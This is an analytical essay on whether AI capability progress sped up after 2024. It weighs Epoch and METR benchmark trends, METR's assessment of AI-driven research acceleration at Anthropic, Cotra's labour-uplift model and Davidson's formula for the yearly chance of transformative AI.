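- the ECI, going back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index, which Epoch built with item response theory from individual questions on several mathematics benchmarks
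- a similar index from WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools.

For each measure, Epoch compared eight curves.

| Curve | Formula | How the speed of progress changes |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | It stays constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | It can jump and then differ between the two kinds |
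| Line with at most one break | BIC decides whether to include a break | It changes once or not at all |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | It rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | It rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | It rises at a pace that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | It rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | It becomes infinite at a finite date |

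Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

Epoch fitted each curve to the early part of a series, such as ECI scores up to June 2024, and measured the curve's error in predicting the scores of later models. It then added one observation at a time, refitting and retesting the curves, until the data ran out. The main criterion, which Epoch chose beforehand, was the average error on models released within six months of the last observation used.

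Epoch also prepared the data in four ways and reached the same main conclusions with each. One kept only record-setting models, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily values, one of them by drawing a straight line between successive records so that a busier release schedule would not look like faster progress.

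On the ECI, time horizons and mathematics, the curves that allow acceleration predicted better than the single line. The curve that separates reasoning models from other models did best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

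On WeirdML, a single trend line predicted scores best, so Epoch found no acceleration there. That may be because developers have not trained models for such a restricted setting. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real break.

Predicting unseen scores protects against overfitting, but Epoch AI chose the eight curves in 2026, when it was already well known that reasoning models had done well, so the reasoning split was chosen with hindsight. The result is good evidence that progress sped up but weaker evidence about the cause. Epoch notes that within the same few months, developers both used more computing power on each answer and relied more on reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful outputs.

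### Splitting by kind of model or by date

Epoch AI later repeated the split between reasoning and non-reasoning models with ECI data from 1 September 2026, and found that scores rose 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The first and last record-holders of each kind in the public table give roughly the same rates. Non-reasoning models rose from 126.19 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 137.63 (GPT-4.5, February 2025), a gain of 11.44 points in 1.96 years, or 5.8 a year. Reasoning models rose from 136.64 (o1-mini, September 2024) to 162.48 (Claude Fable 5, June 2026), a gain of 25.84 points in 1.74 years, or 14.9 a year.

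Splitting by date gives a different answer. Before o1-mini came out on 12 September 2024, the record rose from GPT-4's 126.19 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.00, only 3.0 points a year. The result also depends heavily on the starting model.

| Slower group | Points a year | Slope ratio, against 14.9 |
|---|---|---|
| All records before September 2024 (GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Non-reasoning models, GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
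| The same, starting from the June 2023 version of GPT-4 | 9.2 | 1.6 |
| The same, starting from Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 11.2 | 1.3 |

The two splits differ because non-reasoning models kept improving after September 2024, gaining almost eight points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.5. A split by date leaves out these gains because reasoning models already held the record. The third row shows the effect of a record score that is high by chance. The original GPT-4 scored 126.19 and the version released three months later scored 121.92, so the first score may be too high. That would make progress over the following two years look slower than it was.

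The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that reasoning models caused the acceleration. Non-reasoning models gained 0.3 points in the year before Claude 3 Opus was released and 11 in the year after. Their progress began to speed up before any reasoning model was on sale.

The choice of split also affects the break date. Epoch's separate lines for reasoning models and other models are 4.7 points apart on the day o1-mini came out, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate. A fit that joins the two lines cannot include a jump. The reasoning line, extended backwards, meets the other line in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. A break that really happened in September could therefore appear months earlier in a joined fit, as it did in Epoch's December analysis.

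The best scores across all models matter more for the yearly chance of transformative AI than the progress of any one kind of model, because transformative AI could arrive through whichever models are best. Frontier progress very probably sped up in 2024. By June 2026 the frontier was about 18 points above the old trend line for non-reasoning models, and the September 2024 jump explains fewer than five of those points. But the data are compatible with a new trend anywhere from about 1.3 to 3 times as steep as the old one.

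### Results since the summer of 2026

By 1 September 2026, no model in Epoch's table had beaten the score Claude Fable 5 set in June. Claude Opus 5 came closest, with 161.59. The record rose by 12.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) and by 18.2 a year from GPT-5 Pro to Claude Fable 5. Extending the second period to 1 September lowers its rate to 13.5. The public ECI therefore has no clear second break, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR did find one in Anthropic's internal version, the AECI.

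METR's series continued on its fast trend. In November METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which uses longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

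### Objections to the scales

METR's earlier task suite had too few long tasks. The version that METR (2026) released in January had 228 tasks. Of these, 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. With an interval that wide, a doubling or halving of the speed of progress could go undetected. But the 2024 break involves horizons of minutes, for which METR had many tasks, so this problem mainly affects claims about 2026. The November update also added longer tasks.

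Errors in human completion times affect METR's time horizons more than their trend. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's calculation with the uncertainty in those times included. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. It remains untested whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

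Benchmark scores can also rise without any gain in capability when public questions and answers end up in a model's training data. Developers may also train for the benchmarks they plan to advertise. Ho and colleagues looked for inflated scores by comparing capability estimates from benchmarks that leading companies report with estimates from benchmarks they do not. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, or about three ECI points, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced a gap as large. Even if the whole gap had appeared in 2024, it would explain only three of the 18 points by which the frontier exceeded the earlier trend. The comparison is an indirect test for leaked answers, though, because a benchmark can have public solutions without any company reporting it. METR avoids much of the problem by keeping tasks private.

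People also drop benchmarks that have become too easy and write new ones around whatever current models have just begun to manage, which can make progress look faster than it is. When Ho and colleagues refitted their model on 100 random selections of benchmarks, the yearly gain stayed close to 0.55, with a 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.64. This makes it unlikely that a few benchmarks account for the trend, but random selection would not remove a bias that most benchmarks share.

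The most fundamental objection is that capability has no natural unit. A horizon that doubles every four months accelerates when plotted in minutes but is a straight line when plotted in logarithms. The ECI's scale similarly depends on the choice of a logistic curve. Ho and colleagues found that a clipped straight line predicted scores about equally well, so the data do not show which scale is right. A different scale would give a different slope ratio.

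Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that tasks become harder for AI in step with the logarithm of the time they take humans. He found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. In Epoch's December table, the horizon of Anthropic's best model rose from 6 minutes in February 2024 to 30 minutes that October, entirely within this easier range. Some of the 2024 acceleration in horizons may thus come from the scale.

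The speed-up can't all come from the easy stretch, because growth did not slow once models left it. From o1 in December 2024 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the time horizon rose from 39 minutes to 289, doubling about every four months. The ECI and time horizons both sped up, which is also some reassurance because they use different tasks and units. But both rely heavily on programming and similar technical work.

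### Gains where answers are easy to check

A computer can check whether a program runs or whether a numerical answer is right, so developers can use reinforcement learning on these tasks at very large scale. Epoch AI warns that the three measures on which it found acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and that progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up. If so, a jump in benchmark scores overstates the improvement in AI's general abilities.

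Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, for its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that AI is weaker at judgement than at coding, but they come from one point in time, so they don't show how fast its judgement is improving. A weak ability can still be improving quickly. In earlier work, METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, starting from different levels.

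Evidence from everyday use is less favourable. Naam (2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*) compared horizons inferred from ECI scores with those that companies see in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A constant ratio would not affect the slope, because it would shift every point by the same amount on a logarithmic scale. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. Four months at one company is a short record, but if the gap keeps widening, the benchmarks have overstated the speed of progress as well as its level.

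### What a break in scores implies for the hazard

A forecaster might think transformative AI will arrive when the ECI frontier reaches some unknown score, and consider every score in the next 100 points equally likely. For that forecaster, the hazard for the coming year is 6.4% if the frontier rises by 6.4 points a year, the non-reasoning rate, and 14.2% if it rises by 14.2 points. A lasting slope change therefore multiplies the hazard by the slope ratio.

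A level jump has a much smaller effect. A jump of 4.7 points brings a one-time 4.7% chance that the frontier passes the critical score. If it doesn't, 95.3 points remain and the yearly hazard at the old rate is 6.7%, barely higher than before. So it matters a great deal that the frontier kept pulling away from the old trend line for 21 months after September 2024.

This calculation assumes that a critical score exists and that the break did not change it. Reinforcement learning may have raised scores on checkable tasks more than it improved the abilities that transformative AI needs. If transformative AI needs judgement as well as coding, and judgement improves more slowly, then judgement determines the date, and a break in coding scores may barely change the hazard. But if strong coding is enough to speed up AI research, the same break could raise the hazard by more than the slope ratio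 suggests.

Benchmark scores also leave out price and speed, which affect how widely people can use a model, and they cover only models that someone outside the company could test. A break in 2024 also does not mean that the hazard rose again in 2026. A forecaster who already raised her estimate because of the faster trend should raise it again when the trend continues only to the extent that she had doubted it would last.

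## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If benchmark scores start rising faster and the new rate lasts, the yearly chance of transformative AI rises roughly in proportion to the ratio of the new slope to the old one. If progress sped up because AI is doing part of the research, the rate may keep rising, since each better model would help developers build the next one sooner.

The forecaster in the earlier example thinks any score in the next 100 points could be the critical one. If the frontier gains a steady 15 points a year, her hazard is 15% in the first year, 18% in the second and 21% in the third. Now suppose AI helps with the research, so that progress starts at 15 points a year and doubles in speed with every 30 points gained. Her hazard is then 18% in the first year and 40% in the second, and the frontier passes all 100 points after 2.6 years instead of 6.7.

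Researchers use up the easy ideas first, so progress keeps accelerating only if AI adds research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder. Evidence that AI is speeding up research still matters more for the yearly chance of transformative AI than an equal rise in scores from another cause, because one speed-up can lead to another, though it may not.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safety measures to what its models can do, includes a threshold for this kind of feedback. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force since July 2026. Anthropic reaches "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" when two conditions hold:

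1. Anthropic observes or expects that its overall capabilities progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. This is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The first condition uses a strict baseline, the fastest earlier rate rather than the average, so that a slow spell doesn't make ordinary progress look like a doubling. The second condition is loose because it requires only a plausible link to AI.

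In early November 2026 Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic and saw only the public version, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

### What METR saw

That study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied roughly 2.5 full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

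METR also saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try those models itself. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which put released and unreleased models on one timeline.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose which conclusions depended on redacted evidence, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on those conclusions.

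Some facts about the process affect that trust. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety work. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. That pressure would tend to soften METR's criticism of Anthropic, but it does not obviously bias the estimate of the speed-up in either direction.

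### The estimate of 1.9

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. According to a third-party guide, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, combined with Epoch AI's public data. Few results connect the internal and public scores, so an AECI score is not directly comparable with an ECI score. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two joined lines to the scores and calculates the ratio of their slopes.

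METR's slope ratio for the period since October 2025 was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

The interval understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not METR's choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave ratios from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

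Ho and colleagues tested a procedure similar to METR's on simulated series with no acceleration, and it reported one in 38% of them. If METR's procedure had the same false-alarm rate, the break it found would be at most 2.6 times as likely with a real acceleration as without one. That would raise a 20% belief in a real acceleration to at most about 40%. A much higher probability would have to rest on the interviews and internal measures behind METR's judgement.

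Forecasters who had not expected the result changed their minds, which is some evidence that the internal material was strong. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### The earlier risk reports

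METR has also reviewed two of Anthropic's reports on the same subject, the second as part of its work at the company. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a staff survey. In its May review, METR agreed with the conclusion but found the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and, more importantly, had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

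Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code Anthropic merged into its production codebases, and that the company thought its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

The private version of the August report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

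METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold. A cut-off at exactly a twofold speed-up makes a difference of a few hundredths look important, although nobody can measure the speed-up to within a few tenths.

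### A jump at Mythos or a lasting change

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored far above the company's earlier models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives a reason to expect the faster pace to be temporary. Leaked information described the model as the first of a new tier, larger than Opus, Anthropic's previous top tier. If Anthropic used more training compute than its usual trend predicts, later models might return to a slower pace.

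Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same slope before and after. The unreleased models do not fit this pattern, because their scores kept moving further above the old trend line. Including them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's model reports, to 1.9. If there had been a single jump followed by growth at the old rate, new models would tend to lower the estimate.

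A jump and a steeper slope could both have happened. A few days after METR published, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's chart under different assumptions. One version follows Anthropic's largest models, first Opus and then Mythos, and allows both a jump and a change of slope at Mythos Preview. The slope after the jump is 1.63 times the earlier one. Another version, which assumes the new model took ten weeks to affect research, gives a ratio of 1.69.

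| Analysis | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, jump and slope change at Mythos Preview | 1.63 |
| dprkay, slope change ten weeks later | 1.69 |

The re-analysis has no error bars, and dprkay warns that the pattern could be noise. One person tried several arrangements of a small set of points, which makes it easy to find a line that fits. Still, a slope ratio of 1.6 or 1.7 lies within METR's interval, so allowing for a jump reduces the estimated acceleration but doesn't remove it.

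Another of dprkay's charts leaves out the Mythos models and shows a slope of 34.8 points a year, steeper than the Mythos line's 27 to 29. This slope is less reliable because the chart appears to treat "Model 3 Early", one of METR's labels for internal models, as an Opus model. METR has since identified it as a snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2. The mistake probably affects the 1.63 much less, because dprkay placed Model 3 close to the Mythos line.

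METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is evidence against a jump caused by a larger model, but it does not rule one out. As dprkay suggests, Mythos Preview may have been on the compute trend set by Opus 4.5 and 4.6, with the later Opus 4.7 and 4.8 well below it.

The benchmarks behind the AECI also change. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4.8 on 11 evaluations, down from 25 for earlier launches, and that the scores of all models on the chart shifted slightly. METR adds that models score near the maximum on a growing number of Anthropic's benchmarks, so fewer tests can distinguish the newest models.

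### A late switch to reasoning models

A lasting change of slope need not come from AI doing research. In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the industry-wide acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, which released the first reasoning models that year. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. The break is visible in the public ECI. Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speedup may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

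Some evidence fits this reading well. Nobody attributed OpenAI's break to coding agents, which were too weak at the time. The public ECI frontier shows no clear second break up to September 2026. When METR included all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4, as one would expect if Anthropic was partly catching up. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

METR offers two other explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the pooled figure understates real progress.

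The unreleased models count against a simple jump, but they do not help show whether the cause is a better training method or feedback from AI research, because a switch to a better method also predicts steady growth along a steeper line. After a change of method, the slope should stay at its new value or fall as developers run out of computing power to move into reinforcement learning. Feedback should instead make the slope keep rising. Dprkay guesses that Anthropic's progress was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached two times only recently. That would favour feedback, but the guess relies on dividing one year of noisy scores into even shorter periods.

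The difference matters for the hazard because a late switch to reinforcement learning would raise Anthropic's rate of progress only once, and would raise the frontier's rate only to the extent that Anthropic has overtaken its competitors. Feedback from AI speeding up AI research would raise both rates again next year.

### Overfitting and hiring

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may train more heavily for its own benchmarks than for tests that outsiders run. This could inflate scores on the AECI, which contains mostly internal benchmarks, and METR lists overfitting among the reasons its estimate could be too high. But constant overfitting would raise every score equally without changing the slope. Overfitting could produce a ratio of 1.9 only if it had worsened steadily since October 2025.

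METR's tests give limited support for real gains. In June, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve. METR judged the result consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. It also saw the model misread nuanced instructions and, on an open-ended research task, choose poor measures of success. In September, METR rated Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1, but only on tasks whose results a computer can check. METR based this rating mainly on an exercise in training a small language model quickly and cheaply, and on information from Anthropic.

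Hiring is a simpler explanation. Dprkay counted eleven researchers quoted in METR's report. Two of them mentioned hiring, and one called it probably the biggest factor. Dprkay guesses that the number of capabilities researchers grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year.

Yet hiring can explain an acceleration only if hiring itself sped up or the new researchers were much better than the earlier ones, because Anthropic was also hiring between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of that growth also went into offsetting the increasing difficulty of research. Cotra assumes that the workforce kept growing at roughly its old rate. METR saw the headcount data and still gave AI most of the credit, although that does not show how it weighed AI against hiring.

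### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. EconoTimes adds that METR had no decisive evidence and that Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. One researcher preferred a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

If the pace of progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast. With the same share, AI alone would have made progress 1.24 times as fast if the overall pace rose 1.3-fold, and 2.6 times as fast if it tripled. The 80% share could also be wrong, so the public evidence is compatible with AI having sped up progress by anything from a little to a great deal.

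The interviews suggest that AI could have helped by making experiments quicker to implement. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. AI still could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff described "signs of life". AI so far mostly helps researchers rather than replacing them, and METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

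Staff opinions about their own productivity are much weaker evidence. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. They answered with emoji reactions and little deliberation, and METR gave the polls little weight. An employee may also finish a piece of code in a tenth of the time and then wait as long as before for a training run.

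Algorithmic progress can be measured more directly, without benchmarks, by how much computing power a language model needs to reach a given loss in pretraining. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and its loss measures how bad those predictions are. If a new method reaches the same loss as an old one with a third of the computing power, it is three times as efficient. A plot of loss against training compute for successive methods would show whether such improvements are coming faster. The plot would miss gains from reinforcement learning, and the losses are comparable only if the test text stays the same. METR saw metrics on Anthropic's pretraining, but the company redacted its estimates of algorithmic progress, so outsiders cannot make this comparison from METR's report.

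### Google's steady trend

If AI agents are now greatly speeding up research, the effect should also appear at other leading companies. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

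AI wrote most of the code at both Anthropic and Google, but only Anthropic shows a clear acceleration. This weakens any argument that infers the speed of research directly from the share of code AI writes. Anthropic may have better models or use them better. Its index may also exaggerate the acceleration, or Google's may fail to detect one.

The evidence from Google became less clear on 29 November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. AI may have begun to help more in the intervening weeks. But if research is also becoming harder, AI can contribute a lot to each gain without making gains come faster. His interview remark is weaker evidence than an index measured over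 many models, because company leaders have reasons to describe their technology this way whether or not the trend has changed.

Data on ordinary work at Google and OpenAI also suggest caution. Naam found a gap between benchmarks and the companies' own work that implies time horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, at an 80% success rate. A tool that reliably handles only short pieces of real research can still save time, but people still have to plan, combine and check the work. Anthropic has not published comparable data, so it could be far ahead, as some of Naam's critics suggest.

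### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Her measure is labour uplift. An uplift of ten means that AI helps as much as if every researcher lived through ten days for each day that passed outside, and did everything, from reading to meetings, ten times faster. Her argument has three steps:

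1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms, which Anthropic calls "compute multipliers". Suppose each supplies one unit of growth a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute still supplies one, algorithms must supply three. Algorithmic progress therefore has to become three times as fast, or 2.5 times if algorithms had been supplying two thirds of the growth. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times.
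2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Under a simple Cobb-Douglas model, in which labour and experiment compute matter equally, the speed of research is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of compute. If compute does not grow faster, research that is 2 to 3 times as fast needs 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster research also uses up easy ideas faster, so maintaining the new pace takes ever more labour. After several months at that pace, Cotra estimates, the uplift may have to be about ten.

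Her conclusion follows from these assumptions but is very sensitive to them. The table applies the first two steps to METR's whole range, attributes 80% of each increase to AI, and assumes that compute and algorithms had contributed equally.

| Total speed-up | Speed-up due to AI | Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
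| 3 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 18 |

METR would not be surprised by any figure in the first column, so the uplift could be anywhere from about 2 to 18. Getting from 6.8 to Cotra's ten would require research to have become about 21% harder than it would have been at the old pace. That is possible, but she presents her figure as very uncertain.

The equal weights in the second step matter just as much. In the middle row, the required uplift would be about 4 if labour had a weight of 70%, and 24 if it had a weight of 30%.

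The model also assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for scarce compute. Suppose instead that the speed of research is the harmonic mean of labour and compute, both set to 1 at the start. If compute stays at 1, no amount of labour can make research more than twice as fast. Algorithmic progress could then be at most twice as fast, and total progress at most 1.5 times as fast. If compute limits research this tightly, either METR's estimate is too high or something besides AI labour explains part of it.

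The amount of code researchers produce is a partly independent check. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a note METR published in July, Thomas Kwa considered what an eightfold rise would imply. If coding took half of researchers' time before AI and the new code is as good as the old, a Cobb-Douglas model gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

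The estimated uplift depends little on how easily researchers can substitute code for other work. The same figures give an uplift of 2.75 with an elasticity of substitution of one half, which means that code cannot easily replace other work, and 2.91 with an elasticity of two. If other work were a strict bottleneck, code output could not have risen more than twofold, because every extra line would need its share of thinking and planning. An eightfold rise therefore means either that other work is not a strict bottleneck or that much of the new code is worth little. A reply to Kwa's note favours the second explanation, since a team may test more ideas without finding good ones more often. Others at METR also disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

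In Cotra's model, an uplift of 2.83 makes algorithmic progress 1.7 times as fast and total progress 1.3 times as fast, which is the bottom of METR's range. An uplift of 12, as in the Slack polls, makes total progress 2.2 times as fast before accounting for harder problems. The polls therefore agree with METR's central estimate, while the code figures suggest a smaller speed-up. Neither source is conclusive, because Kwa's figure predates October and excludes gains outside coding, and the polls rely on people's estimates of their own productivity, which are often wrong.

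In the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* used the same idea of uplift. Its author thought a fourfold uplift very unlikely at the time, but said that believing in one would radically shorten his timelines. A tenfold uplift by October would mean either that uplift rose very rapidly over the summer or that the earlier estimate was badly wrong.

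Cotra also notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) within a year. But by the third step of her argument, labour uplift has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice its old speed, and it has to grow faster still to speed progress up again. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

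The same forecaster's hazard depends heavily on this point. At a constant 29 points a year, roughly the recent slope of the AECI, her chance of transformative AI in the first year is 29%. If that speed doubles with every 30 points gained, the chance is 48%. Anthropic would gain about 29 more points by late 2027 under steady growth and about 48 under compounding growth. A year of new models would be enough to tell these paths apart, if Anthropic keeps publishing the scores and the benchmarks can still measure the models.

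## Training compute and the yearly chance

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers have estimated it back to the 1950s, while benchmark indices cover only a few years. Its growth has sped up and slowed down since then. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving gives a formula for calculating how such changes affect the yearly chance of AGI, which he defines as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost.

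### Davidson's formula

Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956. Since then she has received only yearly reports on how much effort and computing power went into AI research, and on whether AGI exists. She knows nothing about chess programs or chatbots. Four inputs determine what she should believe:

- The first-trial probability, p₁, is the chance she gave the first attempt at AGI.
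- The number of virtual successes, v, measures how firmly she held that estimate.
- The start date determines which failures count.
- The definition of a trial determines what an attempt is, such as a year of research.

She begins as if she had already seen v successes and some failures. Her first estimate is the share of successes in this imaginary record, so the record must contain v/p₁ trials. After n real failures it contains v/p₁ + n trials, but still only v successes. This gives:

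chance of success on the next trial = v / (v/p₁ + n) = 1 / (1/p₁ + n/v)

A forecaster who starts with p₁ = 1/300 and v = 1 would, after 70 years without transformative AI (1956 to 2026), put the yearly chance at 1/(300 + 70), or 0.27%, down from 0.33%. The 70 failures lower her estimate only a little because she never expected quick success. If she had held her initial estimate half as firmly (v = 0.5), the chance would be 1/440, or 0.23%.

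The first-trial probability matters far more. Starting at 1/50 gives 0.83% a year today, while starting at 1/1,000 gives 0.09%. Davidson based his central estimate mainly on ambitious technologies that a scientific field had set out to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and allowed for the failures the list leaves out. He settled on a 25% chance of success within 100 years of effort, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. Notable mathematical conjectures gave him a higher figure, 1/170, but he thought they resembled AGI least. He considers all these arguments fairly weak, so the level of the yearly chance is very uncertain.

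When a trial is a calendar year, the yearly chance also can only fall. Davidson's treatment of the start date suggests a way around this: defining a trial as a unit of progress instead of a unit of time. Someone could argue that people have always tried to automate their work, and so count failures from 5000 BC. With p₁ = 1/300, this cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 0.2%. Davidson replies that much less technological progress happened in an ancient year than in a modern one. If he weights each year by its economic growth, the estimate rises to 2.7%.

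### Computing power as a count of trials

In Davidson's compute version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power that anyone has used to develop an AI system. If that amount grows by a factor of g in a year, the year contains ln(g)/ln(1.01) trials. Fivefold growth gives about 162 trials (1.609/0.00995), and 1.5-fold growth gives about 41 (0.405/0.00995).

Suppose each trial has a 1 in 5,000 chance of producing AGI. Under fivefold growth, the yearly hazard is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^162, or 3.2%. Under 1.5-fold growth, it is 0.8%, a quarter as high, because the year contains a quarter as many trials.

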